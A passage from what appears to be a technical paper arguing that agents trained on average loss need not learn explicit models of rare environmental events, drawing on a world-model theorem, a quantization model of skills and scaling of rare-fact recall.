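An agent can be guaranteed to perform well on every goal and still have a model that omits rare events. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, an agent that achieves every goal of up to 100 steps at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent must encode a transition with probability 0.5 to within about 0.075. For a transition with probability 0.001, the permitted error is about 0.005, so the agent's model could omit it entirely. Ruling this out would require goals of more than 2,000 steps.

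Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did well on average but failed some goals completely. They could still recover a model of the environment from the agents' choices, with a low average error. This shows that an agent can have useful structure without a guarantee that it will do well on every goal, but also that it can fail completely in particular cases even when the model is accurate on average.

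We can infer little about which skills a network has from its average loss alone. In the quantization model with α = 0.5, the best network with room for 1,000 skills leaves 2.4 percent of uses unmet. From this percentage alone, we can be certain only that the network has every skill that accounts for more than 2.4 percent of uses, because lacking any one of them would leave more than 2.4 percent unmet. Only six skills are that common. To conclude that the network also has the other 994, we need evidence that training selects skills by utility. The experiments on parities, regression tasks and inserted facts provide such evidence, but the order observed in them was only approximate.

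For networks trained on average loss, the claim that a regulator must model its environment therefore holds only for structure that training finds and whose utility is high enough to be worth learning at that scale. Training does not favor a separate model of a rare disturbance whose utility falls below that threshold.

The network may still handle a rare disturbance well without having learned a specific model of it. If the same dynamics govern common and rare disturbances, a model learned from the common ones can cover both, and its utility adds up across all of them. A simple feedback rule may also work without modelling the cause, as in the thermostat. Success on a rare disturbance therefore doesn't prove that the network has a specific model of it.

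Increasing the scale also lowers the threshold, though this can be expensive. If the relationship Gu and colleagues measured between model size and the rarest recalled facts continued to hold, learning facts a thousand times rarer would take a model about 400 times as large. If the rare cases share a rule that the network can learn and recognise, it could handle them without getting larger.
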